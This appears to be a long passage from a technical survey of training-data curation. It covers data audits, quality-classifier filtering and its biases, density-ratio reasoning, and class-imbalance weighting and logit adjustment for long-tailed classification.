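documents. Reading them would take 90 working years and turn up three examples on average, while the DCLM pool would contain about 200,000. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 100 examples, and therefore 100 million documents and 3,000 working years. These figures assume that readers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they miss half the cases, the required samples double.

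CommonPool had faults of both kinds. Its developers released it in April 2023 after removing images and text that software had flagged as unsuitable, and they supplied a tool to blur faces. They warned that sensitive data were "highly likely" to remain. Hong and colleagues later found credit card and passport numbers in it. They estimated that at least 136,000 of its images showed people's résumés and that the blurring tool had missed real faces in at least 100 million images.

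The missed faces were common enough for a small audit to find, since at that rate a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about eight. The developers' tests had also shown that the face detector found only 90.5% of faces. The résumés made up about one image in 94,000, so a sample of 1,000 had only a 1% chance of including one.

By the time of the audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets 2.2 million times. A researcher found child sexual abuse material in a similar dataset, LAION-5B. Its developers withdrew it in December 2023 and released a version without the detected links in August 2024, but others had already used the original to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

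Targeted searches can find rare faults that random samples miss. For example, software can search a whole pool for digits in the format of a credit card number, and people then check only the matches. This works for faults that someone has thought of and can describe to a computer.

Human checking is most useful for building a trusted set. With three five-second judgements per image, checking 10,000 images takes about 42 hours. If the judges disagree about an image, they have time to discuss it or leave it out, although leaving out every hard case would make the set easier than the real task. The main limit is the number of rare examples, since 10,000 images spread evenly over 1,000 classes is only ten per class.

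### Corpora built from known sources

People can also check where documents come from instead of checking each one. A developer can accept millions of pages in one decision by including a library's books or a government's published laws. Several open corpora are built this way from text that is out of copyright or licensed for reuse. Langlais and colleagues built the largest of them, Common Corpus, and give the sizes of three others. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes a corpus of 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library.

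| Corpus | Main contents | Tokens | Working years to read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | Government records, books, science, code and openly licensed web pages | 2.0 trillion | 50,000 |
| KL3M | Administrative texts and data, mostly from the US government | 1.2 trillion | 30,000 |
| Common Pile | English text from varied open sources | 1.0 trillion | 25,000 |
| Institutional Books | Public-domain library books | 242 billion | 6,000 |
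| Open License Corpus | Public-domain text and open-source code | 228 billion | 5,700 |

As the last column shows, these datasets are still too large for people to read. Knowing the source of the text rules out most spam and makes the legal position clearer, but pages can still contain errors. For example, scanning software misreads old type. Langlais and colleagues used automatic tools to correct such errors and to remove toxic text and personal information.

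The corpora are also small by current standards. Common Corpus has about 2 trillion tokens, while Langlais and colleagues give a range of 14 to 36 trillion for recent large models. Adding the other corpora to Common Corpus would help less than their sizes suggest if they share sources.

Common Corpus's coverage is also uneven. A fifth of it is legal, financial and administrative documents, and many of its books date from the nineteenth century or earlier because copyright has to expire first. Only nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens in Common Corpus, while FineWeb2, a filtered web corpus, has at least 25 billion in each of the 13 languages that DatologyAI took from it. Web text probably also has far more informal writing and coverage of recent events.

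Known sources provide text that web crawls mostly miss. When Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. This is partly because they collected large sets of PDFs, whereas crawlers mostly retrieve ordinary web pages and may get only the abstract of a scientific paper. Two small models trained on Common Corpus performed about as well as others of their size, but this does not show that two trillion tokens would be enough to train a large model. Developers can also combine the two kinds of data. Marin's starting collection includes trillions of tokens from web crawls as well as library books from the same project as the Harvard corpus.

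## Filtering web data with rules and quality classifiers

Known sources supply too little text, so developers still take most of their training data from web crawls and use software to select which pages to keep. A typical pipeline extracts the text of each page, removes some pages with simple rules, and scores the remaining documents with a quality classifier. The classifier is a small model that gives a document a higher score the more it resembles a reference set the developer considers good and the less it resembles the pool of crawled documents.

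### From web page to document

Common Crawl stores web pages as HTML, so a baker's 600-word explanation of why dough rises is mixed in with menus, a cookie notice and links to other recipes. An extractor has to separate the explanation from the rest. The widely used extractor jusText splits the page into blocks and checks each block's length, link density and share of common words such as "the". A long paragraph with few links is probably part of the article, and a short block full of links is probably a menu. Resiliparse, another extractor, uses simpler rules about HTML tags and runs faster.

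Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same web pages through three extractors and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. Models trained on the three versions did about equally well on standard tests, which may be why developers had paid little attention to the choice of extractor. Combining the surviving pages gave up to 71% more tokens than resiliparse alone, or 58% more after another round of deduplication (removing repeated documents). With 71% more tokens, a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 52.9% to about 51%. Loosening the filter on resiliparse's output until it yielded nearly as many tokens lowered the score to 47.4%.

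The extractor matters more for tables, which jusText generally deletes. Li and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on data in which a fifth of the text came from pages with tables. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the model trained on resiliparse's text scored 11.9%, compared with 3.7% for trafilatura, a third extractor, and 1.6% for jusText. If the baker lists quantities of flour and water in a table, an extractor that deletes tables removes them before any later filter runs. *Dripper* (2025) replaces the hand-written rules with a small language model, which raised average accuracy on 13 tests by 1.08% compared with trafilatura.

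The extracted text then goes through a language filter, usually a fastText classifier, which represents a text by the average of learned vectors for its words and word fragments and runs quickly on ordinary processors. The classifier gives each text a score for English, and the developer chooses the minimum score a text needs to be kept. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with the same classifier, this minimum was 0.5 for the language model LLaMA and 0.65 for RefinedWeb, a filtered web dataset.

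The next rules apply to the text itself. A repetition rule, first used for DeepMind's language model Gopher, measures how much of a document consists of duplicate lines, paragraphs or word sequences. A page could fail if the text extractor left in forty copies of "Read more". A stop-word rule requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Almost any English prose passes, while a list of product codes usually fails.

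Mohri and colleagues measured how much text such filters leave, using a random sample of 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool. They applied each of the first three filters in the table on its own.

| Filter | What it requires or does | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | A high enough score from a fastText classifier | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Few duplicate lines, paragraphs or word sequences | 45.3% |
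| Stop words | At least two occurrences of common English words | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules together | The three filters above and similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, the full pipeline | RefinedWeb rules, then deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

If the first three filters acted independently, they would leave 6.4% of the tokens (0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504). The RefinedWeb rules include all three and others, yet they leave 13%, which means many documents must fail several tests. For instance, a German page fails the English test and probably the stop-word test too.

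Deduplication and the classifier then remove five-sixths of the data that the rules kept. If 2.1% of the whole 240-trillion-token pool survived filtering, about 5 trillion tokens would remain, but the published DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. Duplicates probably explain much of the difference, because a larger sample contains more copies of the same page.

### How a quality classifier works

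The rules can reject a page of garbled characters, but they let through a dull advertisement in correct English as easily as the baker's explanation. A classifier is meant to tell the advertisement from the explanation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps.

The first step turns every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar documents close together. Nait Saada and colleagues use a small language model that produces 384 numbers per document. The second step takes equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the pool and trains a logistic regression to predict which set each came from. This model multiplies each of the 384 numbers by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The third step scores a sample of the pool to find the cut-off that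 separates the top k% of documents from the rest. The pipeline then scores the whole pool and keeps every document above the cut-off.

Albalak and colleagues separate the function that scores a document from the mechanism that uses the score to select documents. That mechanism can be a cut-off, but it can also be random. OpenAI selected pages for GPT-3 by a random draw that favoured high scores, so some low-scoring pages got in.

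The developer's main decision is what to put in the reference set. GPT-3's included Wikipedia and books, and LLaMA's consisted of pages that Wikipedia cites. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline uses OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, together with top-rated answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that this set is mostly instructions and answered questions, unlike the encyclopaedia articles and books in earlier sets.

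For FineWeb-Edu, another widely used dataset, the developers instead had a large language model rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) explain in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* that the large model would be too expensive to run on the whole pool. The small model has 110 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens at a time, or about 380 of the baker's 600 words.

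Classifiers of this size need little compute compared with training a language model. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) used about 4,000 GPU hours to embed web text in 20 languages, less than training four small language models would have taken. Training a classifier on the embeddings then took minutes, and filtering five languages took about 60 hours on ordinary processors.

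### Why the score ranks documents by density ratio

The classifier learns to tell the reference set from the pool, so a document's score depends as much on how rare it is in the pool as on how common it is in the reference set. The documents most typical of the reference set therefore do not necessarily score highest.

Let $r(x)$ be the probability of drawing document $x$ from the reference set and $q(x)$ the probability of drawing it from the pool. If the classifier trains on equal numbers from both, the expected share of copies of $x$ that carry the label "reference" is $r(x)/(r(x)+q(x))$. An ideal classifier predicts this mix of labels, so it gives $x$ the score

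$$s(x)=\frac{r(x)}{r(x)+q(x)}=\frac{r(x)/q(x)}{r(x)/q(x)+1}.$$

The score is an increasing function of the density ratio $r(x)/q(x)$, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by density ratio. Training on unequal numbers of documents from the two sets would change the scores but not the ranking. A real classifier only approximates this ranking, because it is trained on a limited number of documents and an embedding discards part of their content.

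Suppose the reference set consists of answered questions, and compare the baker's page with a page that explains why the sky is blue. To keep the numbers simple, assume the classifier can recognise cooking advice and physics explanations but cannot tell pages of the same kind apart.

| | Cooking advice | Physics explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference set | 8% | 2% |
| Share of the pool | 4% | 0.2% |
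| Density ratio | 2 | 10 |
| Ideal score | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Cooking advice is four times as common in the reference set, but the physics page scores higher because such pages are rare in the pool. A cut-off of 0.8 would discard every page of cooking advice, including the baker's.

Importance weighting uses this same ratio to weight each document, with the target distribution in place of the reference set. A filter instead gives every document it keeps the same weight, whether the document's ratio is 100 or just above the cut-off.

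### Removing noise, not finding gold

Nait Saada and colleagues tested how this ranking affects a model. They trained classifiers with five reference sets and used them to filter RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, at several levels of strictness. They then trained language models with 350 million parameters on each filtered dataset. Every dataset was large enough to avoid repeating text, so differences between the models came from which documents the filter kept.

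The experiments measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, and the model's loss on the reference set. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages. Accuracy with this set dropped again under the strictest filters, probably because the remaining text was too specialised.

By contrast, for four of the five reference sets, the loss on the reference set fell at first as the filter became stricter, then rose. It fell steadily only when the reference set was ARC-Easy's own questions. For two of the other four, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. These two were OpenOrca, a collection of three million questions with machine-written answers, and KnowledgePile, a million documents gathered from the web for their factual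 content.

A rising loss means that the filtered text has moved away from the reference set. Suppose a model learned the distribution $p_k$ of the filtered text perfectly. Its expected loss on the reference set would then be

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[-\log p_k(x)\big]=H(r)+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_k).$$

The first term, the entropy of the reference set, does not depend on the filter. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Real models do not learn the distribution perfectly, but this decomposition is a reasonable way to interpret the U-shaped curves.

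The density ratio explains how a filter built on a reference set can make the remaining text less like that set. The filter first removes mostly junk that the reference set hardly contains, so the remaining text looks more like the reference set. As the cut-off rises, it starts to remove the kinds of text that the reference set shares with the pool, such as the cooking advice in the example, and so would remove part of the reference set too.

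Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by sorting KnowledgePile's documents into ten equal groups by classifier score. With stricter filtering, the models' loss fell steadily on the top-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. Averaging over all ten groups gave the U-shaped curve. They then continued training a larger model on either the top tenth of KnowledgePile or all of it, with the same number of tokens. Only the top tenth improved accuracy on ARC-Easy. The top-scoring documents, which look least like ordinary web text, were therefore the more useful part of the reference set for that test, which is why stricter filtering could raise accuracy while the loss got worse.

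Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether a developer with unlimited reference data should still filter. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool as a new, very large reference set. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier with it as the reference set, and a model trained on the top 1% by that classifier's scores reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtering can help more than collecting additional reference data. However, their large reference set was itself loosely filtered web text, so the experiment partly repeats the finding that a strict filter beats a loose one. It does not show that filtered web pages are better than an equally large collection of carefully edited text.

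They also doubt that the scores measure quality in general. If one dataset is cleaner than another, they argue, a model trained on the clean data should sometimes do better even on the dirty data than a model trained on that data, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling the words in some documents, but it did not hold consistently when they divided the pool by classifier score. As expected, models trained on documents with middling scores predicted the bottom 30% better than models trained on the bottom 30% itself. But these models also predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5%, possibly because the middle groups were more varied.

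### Matching the reference set instead

Importance resampling reproduces the reference set's mix by drawing documents from the pool with probability proportional to their density ratio. In the example, cooking advice makes up 4% of the pool and has a ratio of 2, while physics explanations make up 0.2% and have a ratio of 10. The expected proportion of cooking to physics in the sample is 4 × 2 to 0.2 × 10, or four to one, as in the reference set. A filter that keeps both kinds leaves them at the pool's proportion of twenty to one, and a stricter filter leaves only physics.

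Nait Saada and colleagues compared their filters with CRISP, a version of this method that sorts the pool into clusters of similar documents and draws from each cluster according to its share of the reference set. They used 4,096 clusters when the reference set was OpenOrca and 260,000 when it was ARC-Easy's questions. CRISP gave a low loss on the reference set in both cases, as intended. It also gave better accuracy on ARC-Easy than the classifier did when ARC-Easy was the reference set, but the classifier gave better accuracy when the reference set was OpenOrca.

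The choice between the methods therefore depends on how closely the reference set represents the intended use. If a developer has examples of the task, the training data should match them. A general collection of good text is only a stand-in for what the model should learn, and matching it closely also reproduces its ordinary and useless parts. This advice rests on results from two reference sets and one small model size, but it agrees with the theory of importance weighting, which guarantees a low loss only on the distribution being matched.

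### Gains in other languages and in newer pipelines

Most work on quality classifiers has used English. Messmer and colleagues built separate classifiers for Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish, starting from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web dataset already cleaned with rules. Their reference set combined exam questions, instructions with answers, and conversations with chatbots. They kept the top 10% of documents in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, where less text was available. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text needed as little as 15% of the tokens to match the MMLU score of one trained on the original FineWeb-2.

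That saving is large, but the scores it is based on are low. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. In French, the model trained on unfiltered text reached 27.1% and the one trained on filtered text reached 29.0%. The gains were clearer in English, where filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy from 58.8% to 66.7%, but it slightly lowered accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.2% to 75.1%.

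The reference set also included MMLU questions, so the filter could have favoured pages that contained the test. Messmer and colleagues checked by removing every document that shared a run of 13 words with a test. The filtered English data still gave better results overall than unfiltered data, with 65.2% on ARC-Easy, but the removal cut accuracy on TriviaQA's quiz questions from 8.2% to 3.8%, about the same as without filtering. This check finds copied questions but not pages that merely resemble exam material, which the classifier may well favour.

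Filtering with a poor reference set can produce worse models than not filtering at all. When Messmer and colleagues used only one of their sources as the reference set, a collection of exam questions in 44 languages, the resulting models ranked below those trained on unfiltered text. The German part of that collection consisted mostly of questions from driving-licence exams.

Quality classifiers for languages with little good text can also learn from text in other languages. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained one classifier on many languages at once. In Chinese, the average accuracy of language models over 13 tests was 40.2% without filtering, 41.9% with a Chinese-only classifier and 42.4% with the multilingual one. A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked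 French pages almost as the French classifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, and the model trained on its selection had slightly higher average accuracy than the one trained on the French classifier's.

Newer English pipelines combine several signals. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *GneissWeb*, describe a dataset of about 10 trillion tokens. On 11 tests, models trained on it scored 2.73 percentage points higher than models trained on FineWeb, and on 20 tests they scored 1.75 points higher. The pipeline uses two fastText classifiers, one from DCLM-Baseline and one trained on synthetic text and pages that a language model had rated as educational. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, also combine classifiers, but they rely less on rules and have a language model rephrase some of the text. They made these choices because FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline discarded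 90% of the data, which leaves too little for very long training runs.

The filter can also change during training. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes noisy text throughout and applies stricter cut-offs for educational content in later phases, keeping the top 50% of documents and then 35%. The software filters documents as it loads them, so the developers do not have to store a separate dataset for each phase.

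### Style and substance

A classifier can use any feature that separates its two training sets, even one unrelated to quality. For example, OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained with OpenOrca as the reference set gave short documents higher scores. Leaving short documents out of the reference set did not remove the bias. It disappeared only when they also chose pool documents of similar length for the classifier's training.

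Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether a change of style alone can get a page past a quality classifier. They took 100,000 random documents from FineWeb and had a language model rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Then they scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. On a scale from 0 to 5, rewriting raised the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents scored 2 or less before rewriting but passed a cut-off of 3 afterward. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

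Part of the problem is the ratings the classifiers learned from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 documents, three students per document, using the same instructions as the language model. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. But these were documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

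The experiment shows that presentation affects the score, but not that the filter lets in bad training data. Rewriting can make a page clearer, so some of the higher scores may be deserved. The language model may also have changed the content by mistake. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train models on the rewritten pages, and Nemotron-CC rephrases web text with the aim of improving training. Deliberate manipulation is a stronger worry, because someone can get propaganda or false claims into a training set by having them rewritten as encyclopaedia articles, which a classifier that does not check facts cannot screen out.

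A classifier trained on Scandinavian documents can rank French pages. It may have learned something general about informative writing, or it may have learned a format that reference documents in different languages often share, such as a question followed by an answer. Turki and colleagues say they cannot determine which it learned.

### Whose pages the filters remove

Filters also remove some people's writing more often than others'. Lucy and colleagues examined 10.3 million English-language websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. From these pages they extracted each site's topic, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, people's occupations and other roles, and the country. They then applied ten filters, including reconstructions of those used for GPT-3 and LLaMA, to another random page from each site.

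For filters that produce a score, they usually looked at the lowest-scoring 10% and the highest-scoring 10% of pages. If occupation made no difference, about 10% of each occupation's pages would fall into each group. In the reconstruction of GPT-3's filter, 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages were in the bottom tenth, while 38% of news correspondents' pages were in the top tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak.

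Most of this follows from the reference sets. A classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users link to will rank journalism above descriptions of roof repairs, however well written. Lucy and colleagues found that topic usually had a stronger effect on the quality scores than region or whether the site belonged to an individual or an organisation. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals, although the researchers had expected them to favour organisations, which can afford editors. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

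Language filters produced the clearest regional differences. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Many East Asian sites sold equipment, a topic with low scores everywhere, but pages from Asia still had the lowest English scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. The filters sometimes misclassified English text containing foreign names as another language, and some pages did contain two languages. The figures include only pages that had already passed a loose test for English.

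Lucy and colleagues cite older research with similar findings. In a 2022 analysis of school newspapers, GPT-3's filter gave higher scores to papers from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Another study found that a common filter for images with captions excluded data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men more often than data from others.

None of this measures the effect on a finished model. Removing a thousand near-identical estate agents' pages may not harm the model, and some owners would rather not have their pages used. The study also predates FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. However, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier also gives much higher scores to some subjects, such as science. A filter that discards most of the pool can also favour some groups more strongly than one that removes a tenth.

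Developers can reduce the imbalance between topics by setting a separate cut-off for each, much as Messmer and colleagues did for languages. Solar Open's pipeline groups documents by topic to keep important subjects represented as the cut-offs tighten, but its developers decided which subjects were important. They chose science, technical documentation and texts that involve reasoning. A pipeline could also test each paragraph of a bilingual page and keep the English ones, instead of rejecting the whole page.

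## Weighting examples by how rare their class is

When examples have class labels, a developer can set the weights by counting the examples in each class, without a quality classifier or a reference set. Suppose a collection holds 5,000 correctly labelled photographs, 4,975 of a common moth and 25 of a rare one. If the average loss is the same for both species, the rare moth's photographs contribute 0.5% of the total loss. A random minibatch of 100 photographs contains no rare moth with probability $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%, so most training steps only lower the network's score for the rare moth.

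Inverse-frequency weighting makes every class supply the same share of the loss. With $N$ examples in $K$ classes, each example of class $k$, which has $n_k$ examples, gets the weight

$$w_k=\frac{N}{K\,n_k}.$$

The weights are about 0.5 for the common moth and 100 for the rare one, a ratio of 199 to 1.

Weighting examples by class rarity is importance weighting for a target in which all classes are equally common, and it suits only that target. Suppose the balanced network misclassifies 5% of each species, and someone runs it on another 5,000 photographs with the original mix. It will label about 249 common moths as rare and correctly identify about 24 of the 25 rare ones, so more than nine in ten of its "rare" labels will be wrong. That may be fine if an expert checks every reported sighting, but not for an automatic count.

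### The cost in variance

The effective sample size shows how much noise the weights add:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{5{,}000^2}{4{,}975\times0.5025^2+25\times100^2}\approx 100.$$

If the losses have the same variance in both species, the variance of the weighted average is 50 times that of the plain average over 5,000 photographs, and its standard error is seven times as large. Nearly all of this noise comes from the 25 rare photographs, because they determine half of the average. Doubling the number of common photographs would raise the effective sample size from 99.5 to 99.7, while adding ten rare photographs would raise it to 139.

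*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) derives a similar penalty for neural networks. Its upper bound on the error under the target has a term proportional to $\sqrt{(\chi^2+1)/n}$, where $\chi^2$ measures how far the target is from the pool. If the photographs leave no doubt about the species, $\chi^2+1$ is about 50 for the moths, so this term is also about seven times as large as it would be without a shift.

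Balanced resampling, which draws both species equally often, gives steadier training steps than such large weights, but it can't make up for the shortage of rare moths. In 5,000 draws, it picks each rare photograph about 100 times and never picks about 60% of the common ones. A developer could instead discard common moths until 25 of each species remain, but that reduces the effective sample size to 50, half of what weighting gives.

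### Softer weights

Many developers compromise by making the weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_k}$, which reduces the ratio for the moths to 14 to 1. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, derive another compromise from the overlap between examples, since the thousandth photograph of a moth usually resembles an earlier one. Suppose a class has $M$ distinct kinds of image, and the first $n-1$ photographs cover $E_{n-1}$ of them on average. The next photograph repeats a covered kind with probability $E_{n-1}/M$ and otherwise adds a new one, so

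$$E_n=1+\beta E_{n-1}=\frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{M-1}{M}.$$

Each example then gets a weight proportional to $1/E_n$ for its class. With $\beta=0$ all weights are equal, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 they approach inverse-frequency weights. This "effective number" estimates the variety within one class, unlike the effective sample size, which reflects the noise in a weighted average.

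| Weights for the moths | Ratio, rare to common | Rare moth's share of the loss | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Effective number, β = 0.99 | 4.5 | 2.2% | 4,720 |
| Inverse square root | 14 | 6.6% | 2,850 |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 40 | 17% | 790 |
| Effective number, β = 0.9999 | 157 | 44% | 130 |
| Inverse frequency | 199 | 50% | 100 |

Cui and colleagues tested these weights on a version of CIFAR-10 whose classes ranged from 5,000 images down to 25, almost the same ratio as for the moths. With $\beta=0.9999$, the error on a balanced test set fell from 34.3% to 31.1%. They made CIFAR-100 uneven by the same factor, so its classes ranged from 500 images down to two or three. There the same $\beta$ raised the error from 65.2% to 74.5%. The best of 20 settings lowered it only to 63.8%, which somewhat understates the error because they picked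 the lowest result.

They attribute the difference to narrower classes having fewer distinct kinds of image and so needing a smaller $\beta$. The variance may matter as much, since two or three photographs are very little evidence to base a class's full share of the loss on.

Cui and colleagues combined class weights with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already predicts well. This reduced the error on iNaturalist 2018 from 42.9% to 38.9%. It also reduced the error on ImageNet from 23.9% to 22.7%, even though ImageNet's largest class has less than twice as many images as its smallest. Some of the gain on iNaturalist therefore probably came from the change of loss function rather than the class weights.

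### Logit adjustment

A developer can also leave the training alone and correct the predictions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $k$ given an image is proportional to the class's share of the training data, $\pi_k$, times the probability of such an image within the class. For a balanced target, the correction divides out $\pi_k$. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, do this by choosing the class with the highest value of

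$$s_k-\tau\ln\pi_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the network's score, or logit, for class $k$. The number $\tau$ is 1 if the network's probabilities are accurate, and developers can tune it if they are not.

For the rare moth, the adjustment adds 5.3 to the score, while the common moth's score hardly changes. If the network gives a photograph a 2% probability of showing the rare moth, the odds are 1 to 49. The adjustment multiplies these odds by 199, which gives about 4 to 1, or 80%. It requires no retraining, and the developer can change the target later.

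In another version, the software adds $\tau\ln\pi_k$ to the scores during training and leaves it out when making predictions. The loss for an example of class $y$ becomes

$$\ln\Big[1+\sum_{k\neq y}\Big(\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_y}\Big)^{\tau}e^{s_k-s_y}\Big].$$

For a rare moth and $\tau=1$, the factor of 199 is now inside the logarithm, whereas a class weight would multiply the whole logarithm. When the two classes have equal scores, the loss is 5.3 for a rare moth and 0.005 for a common one. To get a low loss on a rare moth, the network therefore has to score the rare class well above the common one.

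Menon and colleagues measured the error rate of each class and averaged over classes. Their versions of the two CIFAR datasets had 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest.

| Dataset | No adjustment | Adjusted after training | Adjusted in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Uneven CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| Uneven ImageNet | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
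| iNaturalist 2018 | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

Both versions helped on every dataset, although the main comparison leaves out plain inverse-frequency weights.

Weights and logit adjustment can share the correction, for example with a factor of $\sqrt{199}$ each. Applying both in full would correct the moths by 199 × 199, or about 40,000 to 1. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tests such a double correction on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 45.8% with balanced resampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. Compared with logit adjustment alone, using both raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%.

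The class counts may also be an inaccurate measure of a trained network's bias toward each class. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates this bias from the network's average predictions rather than from the counts. Correcting for it raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in twelve tests on ImageNet and iNaturalist.

As *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes, logit adjustment assumes that the images within each class follow the same distribution in training and in use. If all 25 rare moths came from one garden in one summer, no adjustment based on class counts would correct for how unrepresentative those images are.

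### Why the effect of weights fades

Class weights can have very little effect if training is long enough, as Byrd and Lipton found with classifiers of cats and dogs. They trained networks for 1,000 epochs at 17 weight ratios and took the majority vote of nine runs at each ratio. On average, 82% of the 17 votes agreed on an image. Among nine runs with the same weights but different starting values, average agreement was 78%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because voting removes some of the randomness, but the weights evidently made very little difference.

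The weights also failed to correct for class imbalance, which is what developers usually use them for. When Byrd and Lipton removed images from one class and weighted the loss to compensate, the trained networks still favoured the larger class.

The explanation starts with a linear classifier, which computes its score by multiplying an image's features by parameters $\theta$ and adding up the results. Let $m_i$ be example $i$'s margin, its distance from the boundary between the classes, counted as positive if the example is on the correct side. For correctly classified examples with high scores, the loss is close to $e^{-\|\theta\|m_i}$, where $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the parameter vector. With a weight it becomes

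$$w_i\,e^{-\|\theta\|m_i}=e^{-\|\theta\|\left(m_i-\ln w_i/\|\theta\|\right)}.$$

Giving an example weight $w_i$ therefore has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by $\ln w_i/\|\theta\|$. Once the classifier separates the training data, gradient descent can always reduce the loss further by making $\theta$ longer, so $\|\theta\|$ keeps growing and the shift shrinks. A weight of 199 has the same effect as moving the example 0.53 closer when $\|\theta\|$ is 10, and 0.05 closer when it is 100.

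Eventually, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary. Soudry and colleagues proved that the boundary then approaches the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the nearest examples as far away as possible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why whole-number weights cannot change this solution. A weight of 199 is equivalent to 199 copies of a photograph, all in the same place. Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for a class of nonlinear networks.

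L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, so $\theta$ stops growing and the example weights keep some influence. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which turns off random units during training, did not, presumably because it does not penalise large parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, also preserved some of the effect, which disappeared without it. The reason is less clear, since the last layer's parameters still grew large.

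If developers use L2 regularisation to preserve the effect of the weights, how far a weight of 199 shifts the boundary depends on the strength of the penalty. They normally choose that strength for other reasons.

### When the weights still matter

Later work mostly confirms that the effect of weights fades, but finds exceptions. Vo also found that L2 regularisation, unlike dropout, restored some of the effect, but only when the classes were equally large. When one animal had up to 16 times as many images as the other, neither weights alone nor weights with L2 regularisation corrected the imbalance. Weights did correct a 10-to-1 imbalance on simple two-dimensional data, even for a small neural network.

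Changing the weights during training does not prevent the fading either. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, 2022) prove that the final model is nearly the same as one trained without weights, provided the weights settle at positive values. The result covers methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. It holds for linear models and very wide networks that fit all the training data. In their analysis, L2 regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to significantly worsen the fit to the training data.

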